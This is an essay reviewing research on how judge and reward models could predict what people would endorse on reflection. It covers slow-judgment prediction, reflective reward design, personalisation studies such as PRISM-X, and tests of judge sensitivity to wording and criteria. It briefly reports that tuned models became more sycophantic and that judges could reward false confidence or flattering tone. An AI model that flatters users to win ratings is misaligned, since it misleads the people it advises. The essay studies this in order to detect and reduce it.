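*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed collecting many quick judgments and only a few slow ones. Its example is a student choosing video lectures. A lecture may seem useful after 30 seconds but turn out to be full of errors once someone has tracked down its sources. But if the lecture is inaudible, the quick judgment is already right. A model that learned when quick judgments are reliable would need slow ones only for the other cases.

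They tested this on two kinds of question. In the Fermi task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a politician's or journalist's statement was true, and could search the web. On each Fermi question, people gave a probability after 15 seconds, then could change it during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. For Politifact, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

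The aim was to predict the last of the three answers. Evans and colleagues scored each method by its mean squared error:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,u)\in T}\big[h(q,u,2)-\hat{h}(q,u,2)\big]^2$$

Here h(q, u, 2) is the slow judgment of person u on question q, ĥ is the model's prediction of it, and T is the set of held-out pairs of questions and people. If the slow judgment is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.6, the squared error is 0.09.

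The Fermi dataset had 18,577 judgments from 619 people, and the Politifact dataset had 7,974 from 594. The researchers also hid most of the slow judgments during training to imitate a dataset that would be cheaper to collect. In the most extreme version, only 3% of the training pairs kept their slow judgments.

Most of the methods came from recommender systems, which predict one person's rating from the ratings of similar people. Another method, hierarchical regression, pooled everyone's answers to a question and estimated how they changed with time. It didn't use information about who was answering or what the question said.

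| Error in predicting slow judgments | Politifact, all slow labels | Politifact, 3% | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
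| Know the truth, predict certainty | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Know the truth, predict the average answer | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

With all the slow labels, hierarchical regression reduced the error by 29% on Fermi questions and 10% on Politifact, compared with always predicting 50%. With only 3% of the slow labels, the best method reduced it by 19% and 7%. Quick judgments can therefore replace many slow ones, at least on these tasks. But hierarchical regression only works for questions that other people have already answered. A policy in training keeps writing new responses, so a reward model has to predict judgments from the text.

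The methods in the last two rows had access to the correct answers. Predicting that people would be certain of the truth was much worse than always predicting 50%, because many people were still unsure after several minutes. A judge model can make the same mistake about endorsement if it works out the best answer and assumes the person would reach it too. Predicting the average answer that people gave to true or false statements worked far better. Current language models know many of these facts and could probably do something similar for such questions.

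Evans and colleagues concluded that their data was unlikely to be a good testing ground. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped. People could also stop early, so some "slow" judgments may have taken under 30 seconds. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled. The language models they tried overfitted because each task had fewer than 2,500 questions. Better pretraining since 2018 has presumably solved much of the overfitting problem, but a better dataset would still need people to think harder and answer more questions.

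They had also planned a task closer to endorsement, in which machine learning researchers would judge how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

### Extrapolating from longer and longer review

An informal proposal called extrapolated reward would apply a similar idea directly to training. People first rate the model's answers as usual. They then re-examine some of the answers more carefully, and may find that one they liked was deceptive. They repeat this with more time and effort each round, while the model learns how earlier ratings relate to later ones. When used, the model acts on the rating it predicts people would give with unlimited time to think.

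Suppose reviewers rate an answer 8 out of 10 after one minute, 6 after ten minutes, and 5 after a hundred. The second drop is half the first, so if the pattern continues, the rating approaches 8 − 2 − 1 − 0.5 − … = 4. This estimate is reasonable if review uncovers small flaws at a steady rate. But if a reviewer discovers in the fourth round that the answer cites an invented source, the rating may fall to 1. A model could not predict that fall from the first three ratings alone, and would have to recognise the kind of answer that tends to hide such a flaw.

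Evans and colleagues' data suggests another difficulty, which is that the first rating often doesn't indicate what the last will be. Many quick answers were at 50% and then moved in either direction. Ratings may also never settle on one value if the outcome depends on which considerations reviewers think about first. The proposal is only a sketch and hasn't been tested in an experiment. Its most practical element is that people need to review only a sample of answers carefully, provided the model can generalise from those to the rest.

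### Turning one person's reflection into a reward

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that helps one person work out what they mean by a value, then judges new behaviour on their behalf. In the first study, participants watched a blue agent move around a six-by-six grid of apples and garbage and decided whether it behaved respectfully. The grid had four orchards, each belonging to a different agent.

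The method begins with a preference-construction loop:

1. The system sorts recordings of the agent into clusters and picks the most typical one from each, so that the person sees varied behaviour. She explains in one to three sentences whether each is respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features she is using and suggests others. It might guess that she wants the agent to stay in its own orchard, and ask whether stealing apples or picking up garbage matters too.
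3. She replies. If her idea of respect has changed, she can go back and explain the first recordings again.

Once she is satisfied, an uncertainty-reduction loop begins. A language model reads the whole conversation and a text version of each new recording, and gives a probability p(1) that she would call it respectful and p(0) that she would not. The uncertainty about a recording τ is

$$U(\tau) = 1 - |p(1 \mid \tau) - p(0 \mid \tau)|$$

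Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The system asks her to explain the recording with the highest uncertainty, adds her answer to the conversation, and repeats this until no recording's uncertainty is above a set threshold.

The language model can then act as her reward function. It gives a new recording a reward of 1 if p(1) is larger than p(0), and 0 otherwise. The model is not trained on her answers, so all it learns about her comes from the conversation in its prompt. The reward also ignores how confident the model is, because a p(1) of 0.51 gives the same reward as a p(1) of 0.99.

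Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. An earlier preprint, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), names GPT-4 Turbo as the model that suggested features. The 21 participants in the first study came from the University of Waterloo. They went through each loop at most once, then labelled the same 50 scenarios. Nine others did the same for dilemmas in which a self-driving car can't avoid an accident and must either stay on course or swerve.

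The researchers compared the system with one without reflective dialogue and with small neural networks trained on 30 labels per person. They tested all of them on each person's remaining 20 labels.

| Accuracy on held-out labels | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
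| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The first column shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would get 50%. The reported gain of "9–12%" is the difference between the first two rows, in percentage points. The gain is fairly certain for respect (95% confidence interval of 5 to 13 points) and much less certain for the car dilemmas (4 to 27).

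The dialogue needed only four examples from each person in the first study and six in the second. In the car study, however, labeling would have been a better use of people's time. The conversation took 18 minutes on average, while 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes and produced a much more accurate network, although the network had an easier input, a list of 26 numbers describing each dilemma. In the respect study, where people agreed with one another less, the conversation was worth the extra time.

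### Did reflection change anyone's mind?

Participants labelled the scenarios only after the conversation, so the study can't show whether any judgments changed. There is some indirect evidence that some did. Seven of the 21 participants in the respect study went back to explain the first recordings again, as did one of the nine in the car study. Several also said in interviews that examples or suggestions had broadened their idea of respect, while others kept the same rules throughout.

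The comparison between the first two rows doesn't show whether the gain came from reflection either. According to the preprint, both versions came from the same session, and the version without reflection used only what people had said before the reflective questions. The full version therefore had more of each person's own words about what mattered to them, which could have improved its predictions even if they had known their view from the start. Blair and colleagues report that the dialogue helped when participants held fixed opinions, which suggests that part of the gain came from better communication rather than reflection.

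The language model may also have influenced the labels it later had to predict. Suppose it suggests that a respectful agent picks up garbage, and the participant, who hadn't thought of this, adopts the idea. Her labels now follow a criterion the model proposed, which probably makes them easier for a model to predict. She may have learned something about her values or accepted a plausible suggestion that she would drop the next day. Collecting a second set of labels from her a week later would help distinguish these possibilities.

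Blair and colleagues did not train an agent on any of the reward functions, so the 68% accuracy on scenarios chosen in advance doesn't show how accurate the reward would be when a policy is trained to maximise it. They also note that calling a language model throughout training could cost too much, and suggest having it write the person's criteria as code, which would be cheaper to run but less flexible.

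### What a person's past judgments add

Blair and colleagues' system gets to know someone by asking questions. Another way is to show a judge model how that person decided earlier cases. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 comparisons of chatbot responses, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Annotators could choose either response or "neutral". They later watched a replay of their clicks and explained their decisions aloud. The paper calls this retrospective reasoning, but it differs from retrospective endorsement because annotators explained their original judgments and didn't revise them.

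For each annotator, the researchers set aside 40 comparisons as possible examples and tested the judge on the other 60. They gave the judge between one and eight examples. It first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference and, if so, then predicted which response she would choose. The researchers tried four models, four numbers of examples, and four kinds of information about each example.

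Averaged over all these settings, the examples raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. The best overall setting used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the spoken reasons. It reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, which were 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than the same model without examples. Examples with reasons helped more than examples with only judgments, while records of clicks and reading time tended to make predictions worse. Examples from the annotator whose judgments were being predicted also worked better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the judge learned something about individuals.

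On average, the method was not reliably better than always guessing the annotator's most frequent label. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judge predicted her label correctly about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for picking one of the three labels at random. He and colleagues argue that this still shows some signal about individual annotators, because predicting the majority label would always be wrong in those cases.

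The judge also did worse with annotators who often chose "neutral", especially on helpfulness. That could be a problem for predicting endorsement, since the views of people who can't decide at first may depend most on further thought.

The most useful finding here for a developer collecting reflective judgments is that spoken reasons are valuable. If a woman reports after a week that she now endorses the cautious advice about her savings, she might fear losing the money, distrust the business, or want to protect the friendship, and her verdict alone doesn't show which. Her reason would help a model predict what she would think of a safer investment with the same friend. But He and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation given afterwards may partly rationalise the decision. Reasons also took roughly five times as long to collect as the interface records.

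### What people say they value and what they reward

A developer could also ask people what they care about in general and use the answers to predict their verdicts. The PRISM dataset, from late 2023, allows a large-scale test of this. Participants first rated how important it was to them that an AI's responses be, for example, factual, safe or creative. They then held several conversations, and in each one rated up to four models' answers to their opening message from 1 to 100.

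Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. They examined whether people who said an attribute mattered to them also gave it more weight in their ratings. The result depended on how they measured the attribute.

They first used features of the text, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words as a measure of how factual and informative a response was. With these measures, people's stated priorities made no detectable difference to their ratings. They then used other participants' opinions of the model that had written the response, and found that people who cared more about an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. When one analysis included both measures, a priority one standard deviation higher added 0.00 rating points to the weight on the text feature and 0.85 to the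 weight on the perceived quality.

With only the first result, it would be tempting to conclude that people say they value facts but reward something else, and that their stated priorities are the more reflective judgment. The second result makes this much less convincing. Counting numbers and capitals was a poor measure of how factual a response seemed to readers, so the apparent gap came at least partly from the measurement. (The perceived qualities have limits too. They are averages over many responses, and models that people saw as strong on one attribute were usually strong on the others.)

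Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey hadn't asked about it. Among answers to the same message, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher when other measured features were equal. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, but their priorities among the seven abstract attributes didn't predict how much weight they gave it. A developer who wants to know whether users would endorse longer answers should therefore ask about length directly.

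Chen and colleagues then tested how much personal information improved predictions of which response a person would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve predictions, and adding demographic information made them slightly worse. The most useful personal information, such as earlier written requests about length, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the original model with a better one that also used no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

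The analysis still found stable differences between participants, especially in how much they rewarded length. But half the participants had six conversations or fewer, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations barely correlated with those from the other half (0.02). Simulations showed that a correlation this low is to be expected from so little data, even if the differences are real.

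For immediate approval, then, a developer with only a few conversations per user will probably gain more from improving the shared model than from adding personal data. The same may not hold for reflective endorsement. Personal data could matter more after reflection if people who enjoy the same encouraging answer later endorse different advice, or less if reflection removes passing moods and leads most people to the same sensible conclusion. We can't tell which from PRISM, because its participants rated each response during the conversation and never returned to it.

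### The same people two years later

In 2025, 530 PRISM participants came back for a second study, reported in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was Llama 3.1 8B without further tuning. A second was the same model tuned on everyone's 2023 ratings, and a third was tuned on the same ratings with an added component that learned each person's own preferences. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

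Participants rated the personally tuned model 5.8 points higher than the original on a scale of 0 to 100, and the one tuned on pooled ratings 4.3 points higher. Individual tuning therefore added about 1.5 points over pooled tuning. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result, and it is better evidence for developers because real people judged both kinds of model.

Both tuned models also became more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale as scored by a judge model, and participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher. Personalisation alone therefore doesn't shift training from what people approve of to what they would endorse on reflection, because a model can learn which flattery a particular person likes.

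Kirk and colleagues also showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is one of the few cases in which people revisited a judgment about AI after a long time. The high agreement suggests that broad preferences are fairly stable, although people may be inclined to agree with their own words, and 47% edited their statement when given the option. The statements were also general, so someone could still want "honest and direct" answers after two years but regret giving a top rating to a particular flattering answer.

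A twin experiment tested whether GPT-4o could stand in for these people. It was given each person's demographics, stated preferences, description of their values and four conversations, and it ranked the models. Its overall ranking was close to the human one, with a correlation of 0.99 between the model strengths estimated from each. But it identified an individual's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on their favourite 69% of the time. A judge could therefore predict well what a population would endorse on average and still be unreliable about an individual user.

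### What a suitable dataset would contain

To train and test a predictor of endorsement, a developer needs each person's immediate and later judgments of the same response. Evans and colleagues collected such pairs, but the judgments concerned questions of fact and were made within a few minutes. Shoppers in the *RLHS* experiments also rated a chatbot before and after the outcome, but those ratings were used to evaluate the chatbots, not to train a model.

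The dataset also needs a comparison group, because people change their answers even without reflecting. Suppose 100 people choose between the two responses about the catering business, then spend a week discussing the question with friends, and 30 of them switch. If 20 of 100 people in the comparison group switch when asked again after a week without discussing it, reflection accounts for only about ten of the 30 switches. He and colleagues list a delayed retest among the measurements their study lacks, so they can't say how accurate a perfect predictor could be, even for immediate judgments.

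These numbers also provide a baseline for judging the model. Repeating each person's first choice would be right 70% of the time, so a model with 70% accuracy may have learned nothing about reflection. The model has to predict who will switch and in which direction. It should also be tested on people and topics that are absent from the training data. Otherwise it could do well by memorizing how a given person answers, or how most people in the study came to see a given dilemma.

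Money is probably not the main obstacle to collecting judgments after a short period of reflection. If people spent ten minutes on each of the 135,296 human comparisons behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant, at the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, wages would total about £270,000. A large AI company could afford that, though ten minutes may not be enough to change a considered view. Judgments after a year are harder to collect, even with higher pay, partly because some participants will drop out before then.

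## Testing whether the judgments track more than wording

A developer can find out that a judge model is bad at predicting endorsement without waiting a year. Suppose the judge reads the two responses about the $30,000, along with the question "which would this user endorse on reflection?", and picks the cautious one. That may well be right, but the judge could have reached its verdict in several ways unrelated to the user's reflection. A developer can rule out most of these by running the judge again with small changes.

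### Five explanations for one verdict

The judge may have picked the response it rates higher, regardless of the question. It may have predicted which response she would approve of as she reads. It may have attributed its own opinion about investing in friends' businesses to her. It may have reacted to surface cues, since the cautious response is probably longer, hedges more, and sounds more caring. Or it may have actually estimated her considered view.

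| What the verdict could be | What to change | What happens if this is the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| General quality under another name | Replace "would endorse on reflection" with "is better" | Verdicts hardly change |
| A prediction of immediate approval | Replace it with "would prefer as she reads" | Verdicts hardly change |
| The judge's own opinion | Keep both responses and change a fact about her that should reverse the verdict | The verdict stays the same |
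| A reaction to surface cues | Keep the advice and change its length, hedging or tone | The verdict changes |
| An estimate of her considered view | Nothing; ask her again some weeks later | The verdict matches her later answer more often than an approval verdict does |

All of these tests need a baseline, because judges sometimes change their verdicts when the same question is worded differently. The developer therefore has to paraphrase the prompt first and count how often the verdicts change. This is hard for endorsement because a small change in wording can change the meaning. "Which response would she stand by after thinking it over?" is a fair paraphrase, but "Which response would she be glad of later?" moves the question towards retrospective endorsement, and "Which would she approve of?" moves it towards immediate approval.

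To test whether the judge is relying on its own opinion, the developer could add that the user has another $900,000 in savings, has already gone through the accounts with her accountant, and has said she would rather lose the money than not have backed her friend. Much of the cautious response no longer applies, and a judge that still chooses it is probably not basing its verdict on her. The developer should also try adding an irrelevant fact of the same length, such as where the friend trained as a cook, to check whether extra text alone changes the verdict.

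For the style test, the encouraging response could open with "It's completely understandable to feel torn about this" and still tell her to invest, while the cautious one is cut to two blunt sentences about the accounts and the risk. If the judge switches to the encouraging response, it was reacting to tone. Hedging needs more care, because changing "the business may do well" to "the business will do well" also changes the advice.

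### What 200 pairs could show

Suppose a developer has 200 pairs of responses and runs the judge on each pair three times, with an endorsement prompt, a paraphrase of it, and an approval prompt in the same format. Between the endorsement prompt and its paraphrase, 24 verdicts flip. Paraphrase stability is therefore 88%. Criterion sensitivity is whatever the change of question adds to that:

$$\text{criterion sensitivity} = \frac{\text{flips when the question changes} - \text{flips when only the wording changes}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

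If the approval prompt flips 28 verdicts, criterion sensitivity is (28 − 24)/200, or 2 percentage points. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to 9 points, so the true figure could easily be zero. The endorsement question has added almost nothing, and a developer who trained on it would in effect be training on an ordinary AI rating.

If the approval prompt flips 70 verdicts, criterion sensitivity is 23 points, with an interval of about 15 to 31, so the judge's verdicts clearly depend on which of the two questions it is given.

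Some of the 24 flips may not come from the wording, because many judges change their answers when the same prompt is repeated. The developer can measure this by running the endorsement prompt twice. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that agreement across repeated runs of one prompt measures the random noise in the model's output and is not evidence that phrasing doesn't matter.

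A low score can also come from the test set rather than the judge. On two hundred pairs like the tenant's, where the same response wins whichever question is asked, even a perfect judge would have a criterion sensitivity of zero. The test set has to include pairs where there is good reason to think that approval and endorsement differ.

A high score, on the other hand, doesn't show that the judge is right. It may have learned that the words "on reflection" call for whichever response has more warnings in it. To find out, the developer has to go back to the people involved. Suppose that each pair came from a different user, and that some weeks later the developer asks the 70 users whose verdicts flipped which response they now endorse. Each answer matches either the endorsement verdict or the approval verdict:

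- If 50 match the endorsement verdict and 20 the approval verdict, the endorsement prompt got 30 more pairs right out of 200, a gain of 15 points.
- If they split 35 to 35, the changes were no better than coin tosses.
- If only 20 match the endorsement verdict, the approval prompt was the better guide even to what people thought later.

The other 130 pairs can't help to choose between the prompts, since both gave the same verdict on them.

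### How far wording alone moves a verdict

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides the best measurements of paraphrase stability. It tested 25 judges on 880 items that people had already labelled. Each judge saw each item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. The researchers could then subtract how often a judge disagreed with itself under the same wording from how often it disagreed across wordings. The table shows how much rewording reduced agreement beyond that noise, averaged over judges.

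| Task | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | 5.7 points |
| Pick the response that people preferred | 4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

The researchers had set 2 points as the smallest loss that mattered. Only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded 2 points after the researchers accounted for the tendency of models from the same company to share weaknesses.

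Picking the preferred response is the closest of these tasks to an endorsement prompt. A loss of 4.5 points would mean about nine extra flips in 200 pairs, on top of the judge's own noise. Judges varied a lot. Anthropic's Claude Haiku agreed with itself on 96.5% of preference items when the wording stayed the same and on 89.6% when it changed. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, both figures were 99.6%.

The result for coherence is more worrying for developers who score single responses directly. Coherence remained the least stable task even when the researchers collapsed the five-point scale to two categories, so the number of options doesn't fully explain the problem. Perhaps this is because coherence is a vaguer idea than accuracy. If so, judgments about what people would endorse on reflection are likely to be at least as unstable, since that idea is vaguer still.

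Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that the difference between the two kinds of disagreement can be misleading. One DeepSeek model gave the same coherence rating 63.0% of the time when the prompt was identical and 62.8% of the time when it was reworded. Rewording seems to have had little effect, but only because the model was already so inconsistent. The researchers therefore decline to interpret any result where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

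Their design depends on the paraphrases having the same meaning, and the researchers did not have people check this independently. The assumption is fairly safe for "factually correct" and "accurate". For paraphrases of an endorsement prompt, a developer would want several readers to confirm that the meaning has not changed.

Smaller studies give broadly similar results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared responses to ten questions, 20 times each, under two prompts with the same intended meaning. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. One of the prompts also added step-by-step instructions. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested a change of format. The original prompt told the judge, a large Qwen 3.5 model, to put its verdict between tags. The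 new one required it to give its evidence and reasons first, in a structured record. The judge gave the same verdict in 275 of 299 cases (92%). The changes went in no particular direction, so they may mostly be noise on ambiguous conversations.

Sometimes the instruction matters far more than this. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an audit of three commercial AI scribes, programs that write up medical appointments. Changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The jump doesn't show which instruction was right. To tell whether the meaning or the phrasing caused it, the auditors would need to test several paraphrases of each instruction.

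### Does a different question get a different answer?

The obvious experiment is to give one judge the same pairs twice, once with a prompt about approval and once with a prompt about endorsement or the user's best interests. A search of recent papers found no study that did this. The closest measurement of how much judgments depend on the criterion comes from medicine, where the criteria are much more concrete.

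Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote specific criteria, such as whether a response names a suitable drug and the correct initial dose. They kept each response fixed and reversed the criterion, so the judge should have reversed its verdict too. Random verdicts would differ between the original and reversed criteria in half of the pairs on average. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs when a Gemma model had written the response and in 32.2% when a Llama model had.

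This result suggests very poor criterion sensitivity, since a judge that misses the reversal of a criterion is unlikely to distinguish "prefer" from "endorse". But the same judge also did poorly when the researchers kept the criterion and replaced a response that met it with one that violated it. The verdict changed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. So the judge may have been too weak for the task in general, rather than specifically insensitive to criteria. Some of the failures may also come from faulty test items, because another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the contrasting responses, although the researchers checked their quality. They tested no other judge, and current large models would presumably do much better.

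Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier on the text of the criteria, without the responses, and it predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. This may be partly because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The text of a checklist of things the user would supposedly endorse could also predict the verdicts, but the text of a single endorsement prompt can't, because it is the same for every pair.

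A judge that scores several qualities at once may also base all the scores on one overall impression. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes earlier findings that judges confuse distinct criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and often apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt. If a judge did this with endorsement, its scores would reflect general quality rather than what people would endorse on reflection.

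Human raters also merge criteria, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring as the correlation that remains between a rater's scores for different traits after allowing for the essay's overall quality. On one set of essays, the correlation was 0.19 for the typical judge model and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37 for the judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. No judge model exceeded the human with the higher correlation on either set. An earlier comparison, across different collections of essays, had suggested the opposite, and the study warns that these values depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. Merged criteria are therefore a reason to test a judge, but not a reason to think that human raters would separate approval from endorsement any better.

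A judge also separates criteria more easily when they are visible in the response. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), different judges agreed fairly well on whether a response refused a request, and less well on criteria that depend on nuance or context. Judges can see a refusal in the text, but they have to infer whether someone would endorse a response after thinking about it.

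Two recent studies had judges separate what people want now from what is good for them later, but the researchers had already identified which was which. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), a user chooses between something satisfying now and something clearly better in the long term. The judge scores the advice from 0, for clearly recommending the long-term option, to 100, for enthusiastically recommending the immediately satisfying one. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), the judge receives the user's long-term goal and an immediate preference that conflicts with it, and decides whether the response goes along with the preference.

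Judges can probably do both jobs well, because they only need to recognise which side a response takes. With an endorsement prompt, the judge also has to work out the person's goal and whether she would still choose it after thinking. The 0-to-100 scale lists "you deserve it" as an example of bad advice, so another shortcut is to look for phrases like that. The style test would show whether a judge was scoring well this way.

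These materials would still be a good starting point for the missing experiment. A developer could remove the goal from the prompt, ask the judge which response the user would prefer and which she would endorse, and check whether the second answer fits the goal the researchers had in mind.

### Noticing substance as well as ignoring style

Most research on surface cues checks whether a judge's verdict stays the same when only the style changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that always gave the same answer would pass every such test. They therefore measured both how often the verdict stays the same when it should and how often it changes when it should.

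| | Changes when the substance changes | Rarely changes when the substance changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable when only the style changes** | Valid | Reliable, but measuring something else |
| **Unstable when only the style changes** | Possibly flipping at random | Invalid |

The researchers asked judges to decide whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. They then edited each claim slightly, and three people independently decided whether the edited version claimed more. Seven judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when only formatting, register or word order changed. When the claim became stronger, they changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time.

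The judges were better at detecting when a claim had been broadened than when it had been made to sound more certain. Strengthening a quantifier, for example from "this basin" to "all basins", changed 44.5% of verdicts, while deleting a hedge such as "may" changed only 21.0%. This matters for advice, where false confidence is one of the main things people come to regret. If the encouraging response used "will" instead of "may" in predicting that the user's friend's business would do well, a judge like these could easily give the same verdict, and the policy would then learn that false confidence isn't penalized.

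This experiment changed the text and kept the criterion fixed, so it doesn't measure criterion sensitivity. But the same logic applies to an endorsement prompt. A developer who reports only that the verdicts stay the same when the prompt is paraphrased hasn't tested whether they change when the criterion changes.

Developers can train a judge to ignore some surface cues. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this by changing the order, length or format of the answers in a comparison and rewarding the judge for keeping its verdict. Together with two other stages of training, this raised the judge's agreement with human annotators from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the stage that targeted surface cues, agreement still reached 75.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on that stage. The annotators gave ordinary preferences, so the result is evidence only that the judge got better at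 predicting those.

### Which qualities a judge puts first

Two judges can notice the same things about a pair of responses and still disagree about which is better, because they care about different things. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what judges notice separately from what they care about. The study had 21 judges pick the better response in each of 50,013 pairs and compare the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and empathy.

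Judges mostly noticed the same things. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that the researchers analysed. On one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, but all found the second plan more specific. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, including factual accuracy (64.2% when judges chose different winners).

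To find each judge's priorities, the researchers fitted a weight for every attribute:

$$\Pr(\text{judge picks A}) \approx \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Here d is positive if the judge rates response A higher on an attribute and negative if it rates B higher, w is the attribute's weight, and b is the judge's leaning towards A when the responses are otherwise equal. Suppose a judge rates the cautious response as more correct (+1) and less empathetic (−1), nothing else differs, and b is 0. With weights of 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for empathy, it picks the cautious response with probability σ(0.6) = 0.65. If the weights are swapped, the probability is 0.35.

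The real weights were stable within each judge but varied a lot between judges. Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy more than correctness, and the later Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions more than correctness. If Gemma 3 27B were used to provide the reward, it would plausibly favour the response that praises the user's courage, whatever the prompt says about reflection.

Changing the weights directly worked better than explaining the criteria in words. When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to a dataset's labels, agreement with those labels rose for every judge, from an average of 66.5% to 72.0%. They also gave four judges a rubric naming the six most important attributes. Reweighting the same six attributes beat the rubric for three judges and was almost equal for the fourth. For the smallest judge, the rubric made verdicts more accurate but moved the judge's fitted weights further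 from the target. An endorsement prompt could likewise change verdicts without making the judge give weight to the attributes the developer intended.

The method also allows an easy check that nobody seems to have reported. A developer could fit one set of weights to a judge's verdicts under an approval prompt and another to its verdicts under an endorsement prompt, then compare them. If the main difference is that explicit uncertainty and length count for more under the endorsement prompt, the judge has probably learned a style that sounds reflective. If factual accuracy and fit with the user's stated goals count for more, that is better evidence that the judgments track more than wording. Even then, the weights only describe which attributes go with which verdicts, not how the model reached them.

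### What the verdict leaves out

A judge model's internal activity may also contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models on the hard part of LLMBar, which consists of pairs where the answer that looks better is actually worse. The models' verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the models' internal activity, matched them 84.6% of the time.

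Answer length explains much of that gain. The better answers on LLMBar tend to be shorter, and always choosing the shorter answer gets 79.9%. The researchers therefore removed the influence of length, position and other surface features before training the probe. The probe then reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. This is good evidence that the models contain information about quality that their verdicts don't reflect.

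On HH-RLHF, a set of ordinary preferences between chatbot responses, the probe's advantage was about one point and could have been zero. Mukherjee and Sitaram also distinguish between being able to read information from a model and showing that the model uses it to decide, and they claim only the former for the human preferences they recovered. (They could change verdicts by editing the models' internal activity, but that doesn't show that a judge was using this particular information.)

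The researchers trained their probe on ordinary preferences, so it recovers those. A probe for endorsement would need examples of what people concluded after reflection. It might one day reveal a judge's estimate of what someone would endorse even when the judge's verdict follows tone or length, but a developer with enough of these examples could train the judge on them directly.

### Whose opinion is it?

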